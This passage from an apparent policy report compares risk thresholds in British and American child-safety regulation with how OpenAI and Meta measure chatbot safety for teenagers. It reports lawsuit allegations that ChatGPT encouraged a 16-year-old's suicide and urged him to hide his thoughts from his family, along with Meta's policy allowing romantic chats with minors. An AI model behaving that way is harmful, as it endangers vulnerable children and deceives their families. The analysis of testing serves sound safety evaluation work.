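A limit on each person's risk can permit a large number of deaths if enough people use a product. If the invented chatbot's 10 million users under 18 each faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the British limit for the public, that would mean 1,000 deaths a year. Even a risk of 1 in a million, which HSE calls broadly acceptable for one person, would mean 10 deaths a year. The disaster limit would not apply, because it covers many deaths in a single event and these deaths would happen separately. HSE recognises that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total across a population, but it has no general formula for deciding when it does.

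Britain also has no official multiplier for children. In 2001 HSE noted that there was no generally agreed way to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person. HSE takes children into account in other ways. When it assesses a nuclear site, it may calculate the radiation dose for a hypothetical child who never leaves the nearest house. It also applies different criteria when it advises on building schools near hazardous plants, because the occupants are more vulnerable.

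When the public has been most concerned about children, Britain has relied on licences and bans more than on calculations of risk. Four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. The historical risk of death in such activities was low, and governments normally reserve licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. But the public wanted stronger controls, and from 1996 companies needed a licence to sell certain outdoor activities for young people. Britain also banned under-18s and women able to have children from some work with lead, including smelting and battery manufacture, while other adults could continue under controls. This applied a zero-harm approach to under-18s by excluding them from the work, and HSE called it one of very few outright bans based on public concern.

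Psychological harm is even harder to fit into the framework. The three bands have numerical limits only for deaths. HSE also puts a value on ill health, at £51,100 for a case that keeps someone off work for seven days or more and £1,310 for a shorter absence. These categories depend on absence from work, so they don't suit a 13-year-old who has no job and may attend school every day while becoming more isolated.

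The counts are also less reliable. In 2024–25, 964,000 British workers reported stress, depression or anxiety that they believed their job had caused or worsened, according to Design & Build UK's *HSE Publishes 2025 Safety Statistics* (2026). That figure relies on workers to identify the cause, but children may not connect their distress with a product, or may have turned to the product because they were already distressed. British employers also don't have to report suicides as work-related deaths. A chatbot regulator that copied this rule would leave out suicide, the gravest harm that families allege.

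The less certain the probability of a harm, the more weight HSE gives to how serious the harm would be, and it may assume that the harm will happen. This approach would mean requiring a safeguard for children in crisis without waiting for a reliable estimate of how many need it. HSE would normally look to established good practice to choose the safeguard, but makers of a new product may have had little time to establish any.

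## American rules on additives, medicine packaging and lead

Under Britain's ALARP test, each employer weighs cost against risk. In three American rules on poisonous substances, Congress or a regulator did most of that weighing in advance. The rule on additives protects everyone, while concern about small children was a major reason for the other two.

| | Cancer-causing additives | Medicine packaging | Lead in tap water |
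|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Legal prohibition | Pass mark | Goal of zero, with a higher level that triggers action |
| Measurement | Whether the substance causes cancer in people or animals | Share of children and adults who can open the package | Lead in samples from household taps |
| Tester | Usually the company that wants approval | The maker or a laboratory it hires | The water system, often using samples that residents collect |
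| Result of failure | No approval, or loss of it | The maker can't lawfully sell the package | Public warnings, water treatment and eventually free filters |

### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress required companies to show that a new food additive was safe before using it. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a clause under which no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960. Both clauses apply to any substance that causes cancer, however little of it people eat.

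Laboratories usually test whether an additive causes cancer by feeding animals very large doses. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as 6% (3 ÷ 50, by a rule of thumb). A high dose makes a weak effect easier to see, but it doesn't show whether a small dose does any harm. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary in 1960, told Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, so officials should have no discretion to set one.

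The clause came to cover far more substances than anyone had expected. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a cosmetics trade group gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, figures showing that scientists knew of four substances that caused cancer in humans in 1958. By 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 that caused it in animals. The group's list of animal carcinogens included vitamins C and D, which implied that the clause threatened ordinary food. The court thought this threat was exaggerated, partly because the law exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe.

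Chemists also learned to detect much smaller traces, such as one part per billion instead of one part per million, so a food could fall under the ban without any change in its contents. Congress had made an exception in 1962 for drugs that farmers give to animals, provided that an approved test found no residue in the meat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to treat residues with no significant risk as no residue, but the Justice Department rejected that reading in its *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995). The zero standard therefore meant "too little to detect" and became stricter as instruments improved.

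### Why the courts refused an exception for trivial risks

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed the authority to disregard any lifetime risk below one in a million. That threshold is much stricter than Britain's "broadly acceptable" band, which allows an annual risk of death of one in a million.

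The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial, noting that eating one peanut every 250 days, with the permitted amount of a natural mould toxin, would be riskier. But the law required the FDA to consider several factors, such as how much of a colouring people consume, for every hazard except cancer. Its only instruction on cancer was that a dye with a positive finding "shall not be listed". Congress had also rejected proposed exceptions, including one very like the FDA's.

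The judges ruled "with some reluctance" because they saw that the ban might make people less safe. A manufacturer that can't use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million may lawfully switch to one that is toxic in some other way and has a risk of 1 in 10 million. As far as the court could tell, nobody had pointed out this risk transfer to Congress.

The court still found the ban understandable as a policy. It reasoned that cancer alarmed the public, that legislators saw little value in colourings, and that Congress could change the law if it turned out badly. The history of saccharin supports the last two points, since an absolute rule was harder to maintain for something millions of people wanted than for lipstick colours. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin after tests found bladder tumours in rats. It was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and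 diabetics and dieters objected. Congress suspended the ban before it took effect and kept renewing the suspension.

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that four pesticides caused cancer but continued to allow their residues in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. Another federal appeals court held in July 1992 that this violated the clause, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

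The Supreme Court left that ruling in place. EPA officials said they might have to ban at least 32 pesticides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, and the agency's former head, William Reilly, warned that more harmful ones could replace them. The clause didn't cover raw food, so in principle a farmer could spray tomatoes to be sold fresh with a pesticide that was illegal on tomatoes grown for sauce. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the EPA's policy in such cases was to cancel permission for the raw crop too. That removed the inconsistency but extended the ban to fresh food.

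### The tenfold margin for children

Congress settled the conflict in 1996 by passing the Food Quality Protection Act. The act exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and gave them a new standard that applies to both raw and processed food. Cross, in *The Consequences of Consensus*, considers this standard perhaps the act's most striking provision. Other food additives remain subject to the clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* points out that the act did not repeal it, despite widespread reports that it had.

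The new standard is a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result from people's total exposure to the pesticide, including exposure through drinking water and use around the home. Despite the wording, it is in practice an acceptable-risk threshold. For pesticides that may cause cancer at any dose, the EPA has generally accepted a lifetime risk of about one in a million, the same figure the FDA had wanted for dyes.

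The act also adds a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children. Suppose that a pesticide has no visible effect on rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. (The figures are invented.) Regulators customarily divide that dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

10 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.1 mg per kg a day

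The children's margin divides the result by 10 again, to 0.01 mg per kg of body weight. For a child who weighs 15 kg, the daily limit drops from 1.5 mg to 0.15 mg.

Congress intended the margin to cover possible harm before and after birth, as well as gaps in the data. The EPA may use a smaller margin if reliable data show it would be safe for children, and it has often done so. A company that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to pay for studies on young animals. But under the Delaney clause, a company with an approved additive has little reason to commission another cancer study, since a finding that the additive causes cancer would end sales of it.

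### Red No. 3

The FDA still applies the Delaney Clause, and in January 2025 used it to revoke approval of Red No. 3, a dye common in sweets and some medicines. Food companies may use it until 15 January 2027 and makers of swallowed medicines until 18 January 2028.

*Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), the FDA's order in the Federal Register, concludes that Red No. 3 meets the general standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". Two studies found thyroid tumours in male rats fed very high doses of the dye, up to 4% of their food. The tumours appear to result from a hormonal change to which rodents are much more sensitive than people, and researchers found no cancer in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats.

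The FDA estimated the highest human intake of the dye at 0.25 mg per kg a day, while male rats showed no relevant effect at 35.8 mg per kg a day. (The order gives the margin as 210-fold, but these two doses differ by a factor of about 143.) The margin could not change the decision, because the FDA had to revoke approval "as a matter of law" once it accepted the findings in rats.

On the FDA's evidence, the ban will prevent few cancers, if any. The agency accepted in 1990 that the dye caused cancer in rats and stopped its use in cosmetics that year. Although the rule leaves officials no choice, the approval for food stood for another 35 years and ended only after a coalition of advocacy groups petitioned against it.

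The FDA used the clause again in November 2026, against methylene chloride in the inks that mark fruit and vegetables. *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (Food Safety Magazine, 2026) reports that on the same day the agency withdrew approval for three solvents used to make certain food colourings, but in response to a petition from the colour industry, which had stopped using them. Consumer groups say that technicalities still allow carcinogens into food, according to *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production* (Zimmerman, 2026). One long-standing gap concerns impurities. A federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that the FDA could approve a dye containing traces of a carcinogen if the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

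### A pass mark for medicine bottles

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 was meant to stop children under five from swallowing medicines and household chemicals. Officials could not require packages that no child could open, because many adults could not have opened them either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses a performance standard, which sets the test result a package must achieve and leaves the design to the maker. CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* lists the pass marks.

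| Testers | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 42 to 51 months | Try to open the package for 5 minutes | At least 85% do not open it |
| The same children | See a demonstration, then try for 5 more minutes | At least 80% have not opened it after all 10 minutes |
| 100 adults aged 50 to 70 | Open the package within 5 minutes, then open and reclose another within 1 minute | At least 90% succeed |

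The children work in pairs. After the first five minutes, an adult opens a package in front of them without explaining how and tells them they may use their teeth. A blister pack fails with any child who gets at more than eight tablets, or at a smaller number that could cause serious harm.

The laboratory tests children in groups of 50, up to a total of 200. The package passes after the first 50 if no more than three of them open it within five minutes and no more than five within ten. If exactly one child in five could open a package, it would have only about a 5% chance of meeting the ten-minute limit at this stage. If the result is inconclusive, the laboratory tests another 50 children.

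A package can pass even if 40 of 200 children open it, so the standard openly accepts a substantial residual risk. Parents who know this have a reason to keep medicines out of reach as well. For certain liquids, another rule, which appears alongside the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015), limits the harm if a child opens the package. It requires a container that releases no more than 2 millilitres per squeeze.

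The adult test originally used people aged 18 to 45. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with the older group. Many older people found the caps too difficult, and a container with its cap left off does not protect children. The EPA, which applies the same standard to pesticides, agreed that more people would buy and properly use packages that were easier to open.

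The company must ensure that its package passes. Selling a product without the required packaging is illegal, and the CPSC can seek a recall and fines. But a patient may ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap, and companies may sell many non-prescription products in one size without child-resistant packaging if the label says it is for homes without young children. These exceptions help people with arthritis but leave some easily opened medicines in homes that children visit.

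### Did safety caps save lives or make parents careless?

In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996), Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, used figures from 1964 to 1992 to compare the death rate among under-fives before and after the rule reached prescription medicines in 1974. Using a statistical model that allowed for changes in the use of these medicines and for the general improvement in child safety, he estimated that the packaging reduced the rate by up to 1.4 deaths per million children a year, or 45% of the rate expected without it. That amounts to about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992, or 24 a year.

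Rodgers had no comparison group of American children whose parents still bought ordinary bottles, so his estimate depends on a model of what would have happened with those bottles. Poison control centres and emergency treatment also improved during those decades. If those improvements reduced deaths from medicines faster than deaths from other accidents, they account for some of the decline he attributed to packaging.

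The economist W. Kip Viscusi had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He found that aspirin poisonings fell no faster after safety caps arrived than the earlier trend would have predicted. The share of these poisonings that involved bottles with safety caps rose from 40% in 1972 to 73% in 1978, although the bottles' share of sales changed little. Poisonings from other painkillers increased, and Viscusi attributed about 3,500 extra cases a year to the caps' effect on parents. He argued that some people left the stiff caps off, while others trusted them and became less careful about where they kept all their medicines.

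In 2002, Rodgers responded with a study of aspirin itself. After allowing for falling aspirin use, he estimated that the packaging had cut the death rate from aspirin among young children by 34% and prevented about 90 deaths between 1973 and 1990. There are other reasons to doubt Viscusi's larger claim. Families with toddlers were probably the most likely to choose bottles with safety caps, so those bottles would be involved in many poisonings even if the caps worked well. Sales of paracetamol were also growing quickly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of careless storage from the effect of having more bottles in people's homes.

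Viscusi counted reported poisonings, but most poisonings are minor and many are never reported. Rodgers counted deaths, which are rarer but much harder to miss. His estimates already include any deaths caused by carelessness with the medicines he studied, so they are good evidence that the caps did more good than harm for those products. They leave out children who died after swallowing something else because a parent had stopped locking the cupboard. Viscusi's warning is most persuasive about that kind of spillover. The test with older adults later helped to address his point about people leaving caps off.

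### Two numbers for lead

Lead damages children's developing brains, and scientists have not found a safe level. The EPA's health goal for lead in drinking water is therefore zero, but that goal is unenforceable. The "action level", which does have legal consequences, is now 15 micrograms per litre and will fall to 10 on 1 November 2027, according to EPA's *2021 LCRR Requirements that Are Retained* (2024).

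Water usually picks up lead after it leaves the treatment plant, from the pipe that connects a house to the main or from indoor plumbing, so two neighbours can have very different levels. The EPA looks at the 90th percentile of a water system's samples, the level that nine in ten do not exceed, instead of setting a maximum for each tap.

If a water system tests 100 homes after the new action level takes effect, it can meet that level with up to ten homes above 10 micrograms of lead per litre, even if one of them has 300. A family in a town that meets the standard may therefore have badly contaminated water, although the system must send each tested home its result.

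Which homes are tested matters as much as the arithmetic, and the water system chooses them. Under the new rule, summarised in EPA (2024), systems must sample homes with lead pipes first. At those homes they must test both the first and the fifth litre from the tap and use the higher result, because the fifth litre is more likely to have been standing in the pipe under the street. They may not advise residents to run the tap beforehand or clean its strainer, because either can lower the result.

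A water system that exceeds the action level breaks the law only if it fails to take the steps required in response. It must warn the public within 24 hours, make its water less corrosive and tell people how to reduce their exposure. After a second exceedance within five years, it must submit a plan for distributing filters. After a third, it must make filters available to every customer, with six months of replacement cartridges.

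### Replacing the pipes

The biggest change in the new rule is that most water systems will have ten years from 2027 to replace every lead pipe they control between the main and a house, whether or not their test results exceed the action level. Some cities with many lead pipes will get longer. The EPA describes these pipes as the greatest source of lead in drinking water where they exist. The deadline is an interim target that anyone can check by counting pipes, and replacing a pipe removes a source of lead that sampling could miss.

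The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, is challenging the rule in court. *Challenges to the LCRI*, written by Kutzing and McProud for the engineering firm CDM Smith, summarises the arguments. The association says that utilities do not control pipes on private land merely because they can access them, that ten years is too short and that the cost could exceed $100 billion. The EPA replies that the law requires the most protective feasible standard. According to the Daily Herald, the agency studied data from dozens of utilities and concluded that the vast majority could finish in time.

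The EPA judged feasibility and cost for the whole country, so a utility can't avoid the duty by showing that replacing its own pipes would be a poor investment. The public will still pay most of the cost through water bills or taxes, and some of the benefit will go to babies fed formula mixed with tap water. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) quotes a campaigner who cites an EPA estimate that the rule will protect up to 900,000 infants a year.

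Judges heard the case on 30 September 2026, and Kutzing and McProud expect a ruling around spring 2027. The rule stays in force until then, but many utilities have been waiting for the outcome before fully committing to replacement, according to EPIC's *LSL Policy Lowdown* (2026).

Utilities had to complete a first inventory of their pipes by October 2024. WPLG's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026) reports that thousands of water systems still did not know in September 2026 where their lead pipes were. A utility without that information may test the wrong homes, so its results could stay below the action level while children on other streets drink water containing lead.

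## How OpenAI and Meta set and measured chatbot safety for teenagers

American law specifies how medicine bottles must be tested and what result they must reach. No American regulator had set such requirements for chatbots when Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote its own safety rules, ran its own tests and decided what result was good enough.

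### The Raine lawsuit

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for defective design, inadequate warnings, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. They allege that ChatGPT made their son dependent on it, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family, and gave him instructions and encouragement (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

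Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI could have known. It alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 messages in the teenager's conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April, and ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly recorded that he was 16. Yet the last image he sent allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. The family also says that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

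In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages. The amended complaint, as described in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025), compares successive editions of OpenAI's guidelines for its models. In July 2022 the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. By May 2024 they required it not to "change or quit the conversation", but still barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

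Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, calls the later rules contradictory. They need not be, since a good counsellor also keeps talking without encouraging self-harm. A flat refusal could leave a distressed teenager with nobody to talk to. But the later rules require far more of the model and are harder to check, because a tester has to judge whether a long, sympathetic conversation encouraged self-harm, rather than just see whether the chatbot refused.

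In its reply, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT caused it. Its lawyers said that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). They also argued that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). Edelson objected that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted Raine's chats selectively.

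Both sides rely on counts from the same conversations, and neither count is strong evidence of how safe the chatbot was. The hundred referrals measure what the chatbot did rather than the effect on the user, and the figure could be correct even if other replies in the same conversations were dangerous. The 377 flags suggest that OpenAI's software detected a problem, but a flag protects a user only if it leads to some action.

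The case is now part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. A San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Another judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The Raines have asked for a jury, but a trial probably won't start soon, and lawyers were still adding new cases in October.

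That month, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and focus particularly on what it told parents. The complaints also cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a façade of safety. A company that had published an honest estimate of its residual risk would be harder to accuse of misrepresenting safety, but plaintiffs could quote that estimate against it.

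### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis. It also reported test scores for GPT-5, then the default model, before and after a safety update. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but the disclosure is still unusually detailed.

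| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. 0.15% is 1,500 of every million weekly users. OpenAI gave no separate figure for teenagers.

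The test scores are the share of responses that fully complied with OpenAI's guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations. On self-harm, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. With that many conversations, chance could move the 9% figure by only about two percentage points, so the model did improve on this test.

ChatGPT mishandled 9% of test conversations about suicide, which OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to make the model fail. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For real conversations, it estimated that the safeguards and the new model had cut inadequate responses about self-harm by 65%. It did not give the original rate, so readers could not work out how many inadequate responses remained.

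The results also depend on who judges whether a response is adequate. Software scored the responses against OpenAI's own guidelines. Clinicians separately reviewed responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and found that the newer model gave 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, the older model in the Raine case. But across all the mental-health topics, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. This is not strong agreement, since two people who each approved 80% of responses at random would agree 68% of the time. A score of 91% therefore does not mean that any given psychiatrist would approve 91% of the replies.

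OpenAI also deliberately made the tests too hard for its models to get a perfect score, so that it could keep finding faults. That makes sense for engineers, but it doesn't settle what score a model should need for release. OpenAI's October figures came with no pass mark like the one for child-resistant bottles, which fail if too many children open them.

### Safeguards and results in 2026

By mid-2026 ChatGPT was using software to predict which users might be under 18. It applied stricter rules to them and to anyone whose age was uncertain, according to OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, published shortly before the G7 summit in France. The rules cover self-harm, dangerous activities, graphic content, body image and secrecy. Parents can link controls to a teenager's account and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect possible distress.

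The same statement asks governments to require yearly risk assessments for young users, "proportionate safeguards" and independent audits. "Proportionate" is acceptable-risk language, closer to Britain's ALARP test than to a zero-harm target. But unlike HSE, which publishes the risk of death it considers intolerable, OpenAI names no level of risk at which a company would have to withdraw a feature from teenagers.

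OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 change to how ChatGPT handles danger that emerges gradually. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports a 39% improvement on suicide and self-harm cases in tests of the GPT-5.5 Instant model. That figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 83%, or that unsafe ones fell from 1% to 0.6%, and a parent would probably react quite differently to each.

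GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI reported that it applied the boundaries for under-18s more consistently than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This again compares two models without giving a failure rate for either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and limits, warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning appears in a note added to the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intended), but it also applies to tests for self-harm.

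### Meta's written tolerance

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta policy document on what the company's chatbots could say. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine recount in *AI Companions & Harms to Children* that the document allowed chatbots to engage in "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. It did forbid them from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta's standard was a crude acceptable-risk threshold. It sorted outputs into permitted and forbidden ones, with examples, so that the people training and checking the chatbot would apply the same standard. A written standard normally helps because staff can follow it and outsiders can hold the company to it, but this one was indefensible. Careful testing would not have helped, because a chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old would have counted as compliant and Meta's violation rate could still have been zero.

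Officials reacted quickly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and demanded documents from Meta. Forty-four state attorneys general from both parties warned technology companies that they would be held accountable for their decisions on child safety, and the Federal Trade Commission began a study of companion chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues, three former federal officials, listed options for lawmakers, from banning chatbots for children outright to requiring safety assessments that companies would share with independent auditors. Such an audit would matter here only if the auditor could challenge the rules as well as the company's compliance with them.

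Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them, and would limit which of its AI characters they could use. It announced parental controls in October 2025. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general assistant. Within six months, Meta had moved from a permissive threshold to a stricter one and then to excluding teenagers from the characters. A journalist's discovery of the document, rather than Meta's own measurements, set off these changes.

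### How testers measure a violation rate

To measure a violation rate, a tester needs a written rule, a set of prompts, the chatbot's replies and a way of grading them. Companies now usually use another AI model to grade the replies, since human graders are slow and expensive. OpenAI uses AI grading for a measure called "not_unsafe", the share of replies that contain nothing its policies prohibit. This is a lower standard than full compliance with its guidelines, because a bland reply to a teenager in crisis might contain nothing prohibited but still fail to suggest any help.

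A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests that anyone can use to compare models. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one of the few with graded pass marks. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 types of hazard, including suicide and self-harm, sexual content and the sexual exploitation of children. Half of its 24,000 prompts are for developers to practise on, and the rest are secret so that nobody can train a model to memorise the official test. Most of the grades depend on how a model compares with a reference system built from two relatively safe open models.

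| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model "good", and OLMo, a small research model, "poor". No model was rated "excellent", and all of these models are now old. A "good" rating means only that a model is about as safe as the reference, just as HSE judges a factory largely by established good practice. If the whole industry neglects safety, a "good" model will be unsafe too.

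Even the top grade could allow more violations than in the original example of a hypothetical chatbot with 500 million conversations a month. If one conversation in 1,000 raised a hazard of the kind AILuminate tests, and the chatbot failed in 0.1% of those, it would produce 500 violations a month, ten times as many.

AILuminate was not built for children, whose questions need different answers from adults'. MinorBench, which researchers in Singapore released in 2025, measures how often a model refuses 299 prompts that a child might put to a chatbot, in six categories such as self-harm, sexual content and drugs. The researchers tested six models with several sets of background instructions and found large differences in how well they protected children. A developer could therefore buy access to a model that scores well, give it weaker instructions and sell a much less safe product.

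Refusal is also a poor measure when the child needs help. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes an open-source benchmark that covers narrower situations, such as a teenager who wants to hide signs of self-harm or disguise an eating disorder. These cases are harder for a chatbot because the teenager may never mention a crisis.

Human testing suggests that chatbots handle such indirect cases poorly. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) rated several leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, "Unacceptable" for teenagers' mental-health support. The testers found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but could not safely deal with the full range of conditions, from continuing anxiety to acute crises. A benchmark made up only of explicit prompts would not have detected these remaining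 failures.

### What a clean test can prove

The 3 ÷ *n* rule of thumb for a run of clean tests comes from a short calculation. Suppose a chatbot fails at an unknown rate *p* and each test is independent. The chance that *n* tests in a row show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

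*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. The table applies this to the invented chatbot.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1.5 million |
| 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 125,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 1,500 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 50 |

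A chatbot could therefore score perfectly on 1,000 prompts, a large test by the standards of published research, and still produce a very large number of failures in use. If the test finds one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the company would need 47 million tests instead of 30 million to support the same claim.

If a person took one minute to grade each reply, grading 30 million replies would take 250 people a year. An AI grader is much faster but makes mistakes. If it wrongly failed one good reply in 10,000, it would report 3,000 false failures, along with the three or so real ones expected at a rate of one in 10 million. People could check all of these by hand in a week or two. Missed failures are worse because nobody looks for them. If the grader misses half of all real failures, a clean run of 30 million replies shows only that the failure rate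 is below one in 5 million.

Companies can run fewer tests if they focus on conversations where failures are likely. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on self-harm, and every prohibited output occurs in one of those, an overall rate of one in 10 million is a rate of one in 10,000 within that group, and 30,000 clean tests are enough. Any large company could run that many. But the approach fails if danger arises in conversations that nobody thought to include. One of the lawsuits filed in October 2026 alleges that ChatGPT drew a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. If that is accurate, a tester searching for conversations about self-harm might have overlooked the early ones.

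### Long conversations and unrepresentative prompts

The formula assumes that the tests resemble what users do. Most benchmarks, including the first version of AILuminate, send one prompt and grade one reply, but a lonely teenager may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot in a day. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply:

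1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The true figure could be higher, because the chance of failure may grow as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. The Raines allege, as a central accusation in their complaint, that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for prolonged conversations but, judging by a later system card, tested its safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, and so produced an "illusion of perfect safety scores".

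OpenAI has since built tests from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, which better test the danger the lawsuit describes. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in these conversations. That estimate still allows for failure in up to one in 20 of these cases, where a failure may matter most.

Deliberately difficult test prompts make a model look worse than it is in everyday use, while prompts that adults invent can make it look better, because they leave out the slang, jokes and half-finished sentences in which a 13-year-old might mention something serious. A random sample of real conversations with minors would address this, but only the company has those conversations, and reading them intrudes on the children it is trying to protect. An outside auditor with controlled access could check the sample without publishing it,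 but would still depend on the company to identify which users are children.

### Why detectors struggle with rare events

Detecting a user in crisis is a different task from grading a reply, and it is hard mainly because very few users are in crisis. If 1,500 of a million weekly users (0.15%) are planning suicide, a detector that catches 90% of them correctly flags 1,350 people. How useful its flags are depends almost entirely on how often it wrongly flags the other 998,500.

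| Other users wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of all flags that are correct | Apparent share of users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,985 | 12% | 1.13% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 57% | 0.23% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 93% | 0.14% |

If 0.15% of users are at risk, as OpenAI estimates, a detector that correctly clears 99% of the users who are not at risk will still be wrong about seven of every eight people it flags. A company that simply counted the flags would overstate the problem more than sevenfold. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote to its October figures, comparing the task to screening for a rare disease and accepting some false alarms in order to find more real cases. It did not publish its detector's error rates. A false-flag rate of only 0.1% could account for two-thirds of the 0.15% estimate, while missed cases could mean the true share is higher.

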